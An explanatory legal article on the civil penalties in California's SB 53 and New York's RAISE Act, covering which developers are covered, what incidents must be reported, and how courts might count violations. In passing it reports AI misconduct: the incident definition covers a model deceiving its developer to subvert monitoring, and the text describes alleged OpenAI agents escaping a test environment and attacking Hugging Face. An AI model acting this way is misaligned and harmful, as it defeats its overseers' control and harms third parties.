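# Civil penalties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

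## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate the companies that build the largest AI models. Both require these companies to publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe, to follow what they have published, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither sets a safety level that a model must reach. A company that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general must seek in court. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

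### Dates and status

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

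New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A New York governor can agree on changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes those changes as a separate bill, known as a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act's amendment on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

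Although called an amendment, the bill, which appears in full as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with a new one that takes much of its wording from California's law. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore describe a different law. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer compares SB 53 with the earlier RAISE Act, which had two provisions that have since been removed: it covered companies spending over $100 million on computing, and it banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

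The new version of New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 6, 2026, no company can have broken it. The state opened its registration website on November 10, seven weeks before the effective date, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mistakenly presented the opening as the law taking effect.

### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws use the same two tests, one for computing power and one for revenue.

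Under the computing test, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so further training can push a model over the threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training one with the intention of using that much computing power, is a "frontier developer", even before the model is finished or released.

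A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares an owner with it, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Investment and stock-market value do not count. A start-up frontier developer that has raised billions but sold almost nothing is therefore not a large one, and it has fewer duties and no exposure to the main fines.

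To be covered by New York's law, a model must also be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model that New Yorkers can use over the internet presumably qualifies.

Neither statute names a company, and neither did New York's announcement of the registration website, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of developers under SB 53, and Chip Dispatch listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. The accounting firm KPMG judged in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that only a few companies may currently meet both thresholds, though the number could grow quickly by 2030.

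These are informed guesses, because the laws do not make developers publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders cannot look up who has passed 10^26. Official papers can also mislead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, mentions DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model alongside models from the three American companies, but it uses the term loosely for the most capable systems. New York should soon provide firmer evidence, since the state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered.

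### What a covered company must do

Both laws center on a framework, a document that a large frontier developer must write to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). The company must also address risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

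A developer has to explain "whether and how" it assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks, according to the California committee's analysis, but neither law specifies which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. The company thus writes the rules it can later be fined for breaking, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

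A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it makes the model available to others. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The report can be a section of a longer document, such as the "system cards" that some companies already publish to describe their models.

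A company can run a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and no transparency report is due in that time. Both laws therefore require large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

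Of the two laws, only California's protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, and only New York's requires large frontier developers to register, disclose their major owners and pay a share of the state's cost of administering it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 as enacted, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, and the current New York text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) define the term in identical words. It covers four events:

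1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the manner of the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

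The second and fourth items depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both harm on that scale and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as if any one were enough.

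The term excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The result is a short list of reportable events. A thief could copy the weights of a leading model, and unless somebody was hurt or a catastrophic risk materialized, the developer would have no incident to report under either law. Only the fourth item clearly covers a near miss. (SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, under which a theft of weights that damages property also qualifies. That version helps determine which employees have protection and does not change what the company must report.)

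### Which agency receives what

The company must publish the framework and the transparency report on its website. It must also give other information to the state, and the two laws differ most on this requirement.

| What the company sends | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
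| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on another schedule the office accepts |
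| Registration | Not required | Office in the Department of Financial Services, renewed at least every two years |

New York's deadline is stricter than California's both in length, at 72 hours rather than 15 days, and in when the clock starts. New York's clock can start once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. SB 53 counts from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word. Wiley Rein notes that calling the police within 24 hours does not replace the report to New York's office. Both states let a company amend its report later. Both agencies may also designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

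California gave the job to an existing agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the reports it receives. New York created a new office, now named Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, little more than three months before the law takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, would be its deputy director. Unlike its California counterpart, DIGIT can write regulations implementing the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

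In both states, the attorney general brings the lawsuits for the million-dollar penalties, so the agency that learns of an incident has to pass the information on. Under New York's law, DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general, while SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to send them to appropriate state agencies. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Its leader was still hiring staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

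Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so the public will see little of them. Instead, each state's agency will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting on January 1, 2027, in California and a year later in New York.

### What a civil penalty is

A civil penalty is money that a person or company must pay the government for breaking a law. Like a criminal fine, it is meant to punish and deter, but the government obtains it through a civil lawsuit, without a conviction. The government usually has to prove only that the violation more likely than not happened, which is much easier than proving it beyond a reasonable doubt.

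Damages go to an injured person and depend on what that person lost, whereas a civil penalty can be due when nobody has lost anything. This matters for laws that are largely about documents, because a company that never publishes its transparency report may owe a penalty even if its model harms no one. If a model does injure somebody, the penalty does not compensate the victim.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. Paying a penalty does not in itself oblige a company to withdraw a model or change its safeguards. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. They set maximum amounts, and a court may impose less depending on the severity of the violation.

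California's Unfair Competition Law also prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under it of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, so this law may offer a second way to penalize conduct that SB 53 forbids.

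## Which failures can be fined, and for how much?

Each law has one main penalty clause. California's appears in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and New York's, section 1427 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Violations*. Both apply when a large frontier developer does any of four things:

1. It fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or the document does not comply with the law.
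2. It makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits.
3. It fails to report an incident as required.
4. It fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

New York took this list from California almost word for word. The main difference is in the amounts.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
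| Minimum | None | None |
| Basis for the amount | Severity of the violation | Severity of the violation |
| Exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | Yes | Yes |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Because there is no minimum penalty, a court could order a token sum. California's clause provides that a developer "shall be subject to" a penalty, which suggests that a judge who finds a violation must impose some penalty. New York's provides only that the attorney general "may bring" an action to recover one.

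The list follows from SB 53's design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Because the law sets no safety standard of its own, the state can penalize a company only for withholding or falsifying that evidence, or for abandoning the practices it promised.

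### Missing or incomplete documents

This ground covers the framework, any material change to it, the transparency reports, and the summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to the state. The simplest violation is lateness. A transparency report is due when the model is released, so a company that releases a model on Monday and posts the report on Friday has missed the deadline.

The document must be "compliant", so a framework that covers only nine of the ten required topics falls short, as does a transparency report that omits the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that accurately describes weak safeguards has still complied. Because New York requires detail, its attorney general may have slightly more grounds to seek penalties. A single vague sentence on cybersecurity, for example, might pass in California but fail in New York.

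California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted original for five years. A framework with unexplained redactions could therefore be non-compliant. An excessive redaction with a plausible explanation is harder to catch because, according to the news outlet San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 gives the state no authority to review the redacted text. An attorney general who sued could presumably demand the original as evidence.

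Some lapses, such as skipping the yearly review of the framework, are not in themselves grounds for a penalty. A company must summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so one that made no assessment has nothing to send. In both cases, the company would risk a penalty mainly if it had promised the review or assessment in its framework.

### False or misleading statements

The ban on false statements also applies outside the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. A company would violate the law in both states if, for example, its tests showed that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and its chief executive told a reporter that the tests found nothing worrying.

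Both laws make an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". New York's version is in the State Senate's *Transparency requirements*. A company must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely repeats an unchecked claim may have acted in good faith but not reasonably, and one who knows that a claim is false has not acted in good faith, even if it sounds plausible. The exception mainly helps companies that turn out to be wrong. If competent testing found that a model could not evade its controls, and a new technique later showed that it could, the company's original statement was false but probably not punishable.

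The exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that honestly overlooked a reporting deadline or misread its own framework has still committed a violation, and its good faith could at most lower the penalty.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows the kind of statement that might be at issue. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment. However, the complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53. To penalize such statements under SB 53, the state would have to connect them to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's compliance with its framework.

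### Unreported incidents

The clearest violation would be a company losing control of a model, learning that someone was injured as a result, and telling no one. Reporting late is also a violation. Failing to warn the police or another authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger to life is presumably one too, because both laws put that duty in the same section as the ordinary report. If a company chooses to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead, breaking that rule violates the state law.

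This penalty can apply only when an event meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. But the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Except in some cases where a model deceives its developer, an event counts only if it causes harm.

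The July 2025 draft of California's bill would have made companies report theft of or tampering with model weights if it could lead to safety risks, the San Francisco Public Press found, but an amendment on September 5 limited the duty to cases in which somebody is hurt or killed.

### Broken safety commitments

Only the fourth ground covers how a company handles its models as well as what it discloses about them. For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test any model above a certain capability level before release, then release one without the tests because it is hurrying to match a competitor. It could owe a penalty even if the model harms nobody and the company openly admits that it skipped the tests.

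Whether a company can be fined for breaking a promise depends largely on how it worded the promise. "We will not release the model until outside experts have tested it" gives a court a definite standard to apply, while "we aim to consider outside testing where appropriate" gives it very little. The promise must also be in the framework. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies", but such a breach triggers this penalty only if the framework includes the same commitment.

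A company can also change its commitments, and it has 30 days to publish a material change. Read literally, this would let it weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version the next day, and publish the change several weeks later. The state could argue that a company must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one, but the statutes do not settle the point.

### What the clauses leave out

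Both penalty clauses apply only to a "large frontier developer", although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a fatal incident would break either law without facing a penalty under these clauses.

The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay exempt for a while. One with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

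California's main penalty does not cover retaliation against whistleblowers, because SB 53 put whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, with separate remedies. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. New York exempts academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

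The largest omission is that neither clause penalizes a developer for a catastrophe itself. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon and killed thousands of people, the developer would owe nothing under either clause as long as it had published its documents, told the truth, followed its framework and reported the attack on time. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the clauses penalize carelessness only if it also breaks one of the four rules.

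New York's clause also lets a developer argue that someone or something else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or incident. That argument would be more useful in a lawsuit over the harm than in a penalty case, where the state does not have to prove that the developer caused harm.

### The "$20,000 per life" calculation

Shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press described $1 million as the maximum penalty for "causing a mass-casualty event" that injures or kills 50 people, and calculated that this came to $20,000 per life.

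The calculation combines two unrelated parts of the law. The figure of 50 comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, where the threshold is actually more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It helps determine which dangers a company must address in its framework and which incidents it must report. The $1 million is the maximum penalty for one breach of the rules on documents, statements, reports and commitments. A company can owe that amount for a breach even if nobody has died, and deaths alone don't make it liable for the penalty.

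The maximum fine applies to each violation, whereas the article assumed it applied to each event. A company that failed to follow its framework, lied about that failure and then hid the resulting incident might have committed three violations, although it is uncertain how courts will count them.

Correcting the article's arithmetic does not answer its underlying complaint that the fines are too small for what is at stake. If anything, the correct figure is lower, because these clauses impose no fine for a death itself. Victims would have to rely on other laws, which both statutes leave in place. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* provides that the RAISE Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 53 has an equivalent provision.

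### How "severity" determines the amount

Under both laws, the court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, but neither law explains what makes a violation severe. Severity is not among the 12 terms SB 53 defines for its main chapter or the 16 defined in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Hiding an incident for a year is clearly worse than reporting it a day late. In harder cases, a court could consider how important the missing information was, whether the company acted deliberately, how long the violation lasted, or what harm followed. It would have to decide which of these factors matter and how much.

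As worded, the standard is the severity of the *violation*, not of the incident. A company that promptly reports a terrible accident has not violated the reporting rule, but one that conceals a lesser incident may have violated it badly. Elsewhere, New York's law lets DIGIT, the state's new AI office, consider "the severity of any such incident" when deciding whether to pass a report to another agency.

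California's legislature has written a fuller standard for a penalty of the same size. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation of the state's antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. It requires the court or jury to consider any relevant circumstances that the parties present, including:

- how serious the misconduct was
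- how many violations the defendant committed
- how persistent the misconduct was
- how long it went on
- whether it was willful
- the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth
- how far the defendant cooperated with the investigation and the lawsuit

SB 53 has no such list of factors. The most important omission may be the company's wealth. In an antitrust case, the court must consider net worth, which gives it a reason to fine a wealthier company more than a poorer one for the same conduct. Under SB 53, a rich developer could argue that its wealth doesn't affect how severe the violation was. A court might still use the antitrust factors, but SB 53 doesn't require it to, and the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation either way.

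The vagueness also makes it harder for a company to predict the fine for a particular lapse, or how much cooperating could reduce it. In New York, DIGIT could try to clarify the term by writing regulations, but a court would still decide the amount in each case.

### New York's daily penalty for not filing

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* sets out a second, smaller penalty. A large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The statement gives the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts. A company that fails to file the statement or correct false information in it faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

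DIGIT imposes this penalty itself, after giving the company notice and a hearing, without the attorney general having to file a lawsuit. The penalty is $1,000 a day regardless of severity, so a full year without a statement would cost $365,000.

If a company does not pay its share of the state's costs, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It is unclear whether this means only the unpaid bill or an additional penalty of the same size. The penalty provision also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

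Failing to file may also expose a company to the much larger penalty. The daily amount is "in addition to any other penalty" under the act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the disclosure statement as one of the required documents for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The main clause punishes a failure to "publish or transmit" a document, and a company files the statement by sending it to the state, so an objection that the law speaks of "filing" the statement would be weak.

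## How many violations can one episode contain?

With a maximum of $1 million per violation, a company's total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Neither law defines the term or sets a maximum for a whole case. The attorney general would propose a count, the company would propose a smaller one, and a judge would have to choose.

### The possible units

Three of the four grounds for penalties are worded in the singular. Both the California Legislature's clause and New York General Business Law's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) refer to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident". The most natural way to count violations is therefore by document, statement and incident, but lawyers could argue for splitting or merging each of these units.

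A framework that omits three of its ten required topics could count as one violation, if each defective document is a violation, or as three, if each missing topic is. A similar problem arises when a company covers several models in one transparency report. If a combined report on three models leaves out the role of outside evaluators, the company could have committed one violation for the document or three for the models it covers.

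If a chief executive repeats the same false claim in five interviews, that could count as one false statement or five. If a company loses control of a model and the model injures people in two hospitals in the same week, that could count as one incident or two.

The fourth ground, failing to comply with the framework, has no obvious unit for counting violations. Suppose a company promised outside testing and a security review before every release, then skipped both for two models. The company committed one violation if violations are counted per framework, two if they are counted per promise or per model, and four if each promise counts separately for each model.

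Each day that a required report is missing could also count as a separate violation, since the failure continues until the company publishes the report. However, a company could argue that New York's legislature chose not to put a daily penalty in the main clause, because it did write a daily fine for not filing a disclosure statement.

### How California courts have counted

California courts have dealt with the same missing definition for decades under the Unfair Competition Law and its companion statute, the False Advertising Law. Each lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation, but neither defines the term.

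*People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (Tamura, 1979), an appeals court opinion, describes the early cases. In one, involving the company Jayhill, door-to-door booksellers had allegedly made at least 25 false claims to each potential customer. The attorney general wanted to count every claim, which would have allowed a penalty of $62,500 per customer. The California Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to assume that the legislature had intended such a large penalty for one solicitation, so it counted customers instead. In another case, against Bestline Products, about 10,000 people attended misleading sales meetings and 3,000 of them bought in. The appeals court accepted a count of at least 3,000 violations.

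The Olson case concerned a real estate company's newspaper advertisement that appeared eight times. The trial judge allowed one violation of each statute per appearance, for a maximum of $40,000. The prosecutors wanted to count by circulation. Because the *Los Angeles Times* sold over a million copies, a single edition could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute. Tamura rejected both methods and counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. He wanted the count to relate to what the advertiser gained or stood to gain.

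Later courts allowed more violations to be counted when a company had chosen its audience. *The People v. Johnson & Johnson* (McConnell, 2022) upheld most of a penalty against the company and its subsidiary Ethicon, which had concealed serious risks of its pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted each misleading instruction leaflet, brochure, website visit or sales conversation as a separate violation, and counted many of them twice, once under each of two statutes. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

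| | Unfair Competition Law violations | False Advertising Law violations | Penalty at $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court's count | 153,351 | 121,844 | $343,993,750 |
| Removed on appeal | 18,965 | 14,600 | $41,956,250 |
| Final count | 134,386 | 107,244 | $302,037,500 |

The appeals court removed the violations for sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs because the state had no evidence of what anyone had said at them. Training the sales staff to give misleading answers did not prove they gave one in any particular conversation. To count an AI company's false statements one by one, an attorney general would likewise need evidence of each.

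Ethicon wanted the court to count violations by the day or by the number of patients who needed another operation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* that the count should depend on the number of consumers a company advertised to, not the number of communications. The court found that Ethicon had aimed its messages at small, well-defined groups and that each message was an opportunity for gain. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Ethicon's appeal, making the judgment final, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

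### Why the same method may not work for SB 53

The trial judge in the mesh case counted 29,011 visits to Ethicon's website as violations under the Unfair Competition Law alone. Companies also publish frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so an attorney general could in theory count each visit to a misleading document as a violation. At $1 million per violation, 29,011 visits would allow a penalty of about $29 billion, and the mesh case's final count of 241,630 violations would allow about $242 billion.

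A court would almost certainly refuse to count each website visit as a violation. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, and the booksellers' case depended on whether the legislature could have intended the resulting total. If the legislature could not plausibly have intended $62,500 for one customer, $1 million for one website visit is even harder to defend. A framework is also available to anyone who looks for it, which makes it more like Olson's newspaper advertisement than Ethicon's brochures for surgeons.

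The attorney general could reply that SB 53 has no minimum penalty, so a judge could count many violations and then impose a small sum for each. The judge in the Bestline case did something similar, imposing about $330 for each of 3,000 violations. But when the prosecutors in Olson argued that a court would impose only a reasonable total, Tamura answered that the meaning of "each violation" was a separate question. A judge following that approach would have to choose a sensible unit for counting violations before considering the amount.

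Courts have more reason to count many violations when the fine for each is small, because a company would otherwise pay almost nothing. New York's false advertising statute, New York General Business Law's *§ 350-d. Civil penalty* (2023), sets a maximum of $5,000 per violation, and a single fine of that size would matter little to a national advertiser. With a $1 million maximum, courts have less reason to divide one act into thousands of violations.

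### A New York case about missed audits

The closest New York counterpart is a case that the state and New York City brought against UPS in federal court. UPS had settled an earlier investigation by promising, among other things, to audit any customer it had reason to suspect of shipping cigarettes to individual consumers. It agreed to pay $1,000 for "each and every violation" of the settlement. It then failed to audit 20 such customers.

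In *The State Of New York et al v. United Parcel Service, Inc*, the trial judge, Forrest (2017), counted as a violation every package that customers sent after UPS should have audited them. The 80,468 packages brought the penalty to $80,468,000. On appeal, the Second Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court that covers New York, reduced it to $20,000. The court reasoned that UPS had promised to audit customers, not packages, so it had committed one violation per customer. Each failure was "single and continuous" until UPS carried out the audit.

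Under this reasoning, a missing transparency report would be one violation of the RAISE Act, no matter how late it was or how many people used the model in the meantime. The reasoning could also limit the count when a company breaks its framework. UPS had broken procedural commitments it had accepted in writing, as an AI developer does when it breaks its framework, and the court counted violations by looking at what each commitment covered. Counted this way, breaking a promise to test every model would be one violation per untested model, while breaking a promise to maintain a security team might be only one in total.

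The decision interpreted a contract, not a statute, and would not bind New York's own courts. The state also had not asked for a daily count. It objected that $20,000 would make the audit requirement ineffective. The court replied that the state had chosen to seek penalties under the settlement only for missed audits, although UPS had broken other promises too. An attorney general enforcing the RAISE Act would therefore benefit from listing every duty that a company had broken.

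The same decision allowed violations to be counted much more finely under a New York public health law that bans certain cigarette shipments. That law made the shipment itself illegal, and the court left in place penalties of $78.8 million based on the volume shipped. But it canceled another $78.4 million under a federal law, the PACT Act, because the two penalties largely punished the same conduct. The California court had accepted penalties under two statutes in the mesh case, where both statutes made their penalties cumulative.

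This kind of overlap could easily arise under the AI laws. If a company hides an incident and then tells reporters that nothing happened, it has both failed to report an incident and made a false statement. If its framework promised prompt reporting, it has also broken that promise. All three grounds are in the same clause, so the text supports three violations. A judge who saw them as one cover-up could still lower the amount for each.

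### "First" and "subsequent" violations in New York

New York's maximum penalty rises from $1 million for "a first violation" to $3 million "per subsequent violation". The statute does not specify what must happen after a first violation for another to count as subsequent.

On one reading, a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found the company liable for an earlier one. The maximum would then be $1 million for every violation in the state's first successful lawsuit against a company. On the other reading, a violation is subsequent if it comes after any other violation. The state could then seek up to $3 million for each violation it proves in a single lawsuit, except the earliest.

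The wording favors the earlier-breach reading, since the clause refers to a first *violation* and does not mention a judgment. The UPS case also offers some support. According to the dissent in the Second Circuit's *State of New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2019), the PACT Act allows up to $2,500 "in the case of a first violation" and $5,000 for any violation "within 1 year of a prior violation". Forrest calculated the state's maximum as $70,517,500, which equals one package at $2,500 and 14,103 packages at $5,000. Apparently, only one package counted as the first violation and all the others as later ones, within a single lawsuit.

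This evidence is useful but not strong. The federal wording is different, and nobody seems to have argued about how to count violations, because UPS had refused to supply most of the figures the judge ordered. The appeals court later canceled the PACT Act penalty because of the overlap, but it did not reject this way of counting.

Another New York statute supports the same reading. New York General Business Law's *§ 645. Penalties* allows up to $100 for the first violation and $200 for each later one, but no more than $1,000 in total. A limit on the total makes most sense if a court can penalize first and later violations together.

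A developer would argue that the higher maximum is meant for companies that have had a warning, and that a court should resolve an unclear penalty provision in the defendant's favor. If the $3 million maximum requires an earlier judgment, a company that settles its first case without admitting a violation might never face it. If an earlier breach is enough, the lower maximum can apply to a company only once.

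The RAISE Act's penalty clause sets no time limit between a first and a subsequent violation, so a breach in 2040 could count as subsequent to one in 2027. Other New York laws are more precise. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 882* applies its higher penalty to a second or subsequent violation "in any twelve month period" and limits the total. Section 645, as published by the New York State Senate, specifies what "shall constitute a single violation".

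### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer releases two models without publishing a transparency report for either, fails to report one critical safety incident, and makes one false statement about catastrophic risk. Counting each missing report, unreported incident and false statement separately gives four violations.

In California, the maximum for four violations at $1 million each is $4 million. In New York, it is also $4 million if the $3 million maximum for later violations requires an earlier judgment. If an earlier breach is enough, the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three, for a total of $10 million. Neither penalty clause stops both states from suing over the same conduct, so the combined maximum would be $8 million or $14 million.

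The maximum total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. For *n* violations by a company with no earlier judgment against it, the maximum is *n* million dollars in California and either *n* million or (3*n* − 2) million dollars in New York. The table applies these formulas to the same episode, with some added assumptions.

| Method of counting | Violations | California | New York, if an earlier judgment is needed | New York, if an earlier breach is enough |
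|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each document, incident and statement | 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| As above, but the company repeats the false statement in five interviews | 8 | $8 million | $8 million | $22 million |
| Each missing item, if each report should have had ten | 22 | $22 million | $22 million | $64 million |
| Each day, if both reports and the incident report are 30 days late | 91 | $91 million | $91 million | $271 million |
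| Each reader, if 10,000 people read the false statement | 10,003 | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $30.0 billion |

Four violations is the most likely count, because it follows the singular nouns in the clauses. Eight is also plausible, since the company made a separate choice to mislead someone in each interview. Counting missing items is harder to justify because the law penalizes the failure to publish "a compliant document", and the UPS decision weighs against counting days. Counting readers would produce the kind of total that California's courts have called unreasonable even when the fine per violation was far smaller. Treating the whole episode as one violation seems too generous to the company, which broke separate duties at separate times.

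### The constitutional limit

However a court counts violations, the total penalty must satisfy the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits excessive fines. A civil penalty is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of the defendant's offense", a US Supreme Court test that the Second Circuit quoted in the UPS case. California's constitution also bans excessive fines. Due process rules out oppressive or unreasonable statutory penalties, which is partly why the $2.5 billion newspaper calculation failed.

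California courts consider four factors:

- how culpable the defendant was
- how the penalty compares with the harm
- what penalties similar statutes impose
- whether the defendant can afford to pay

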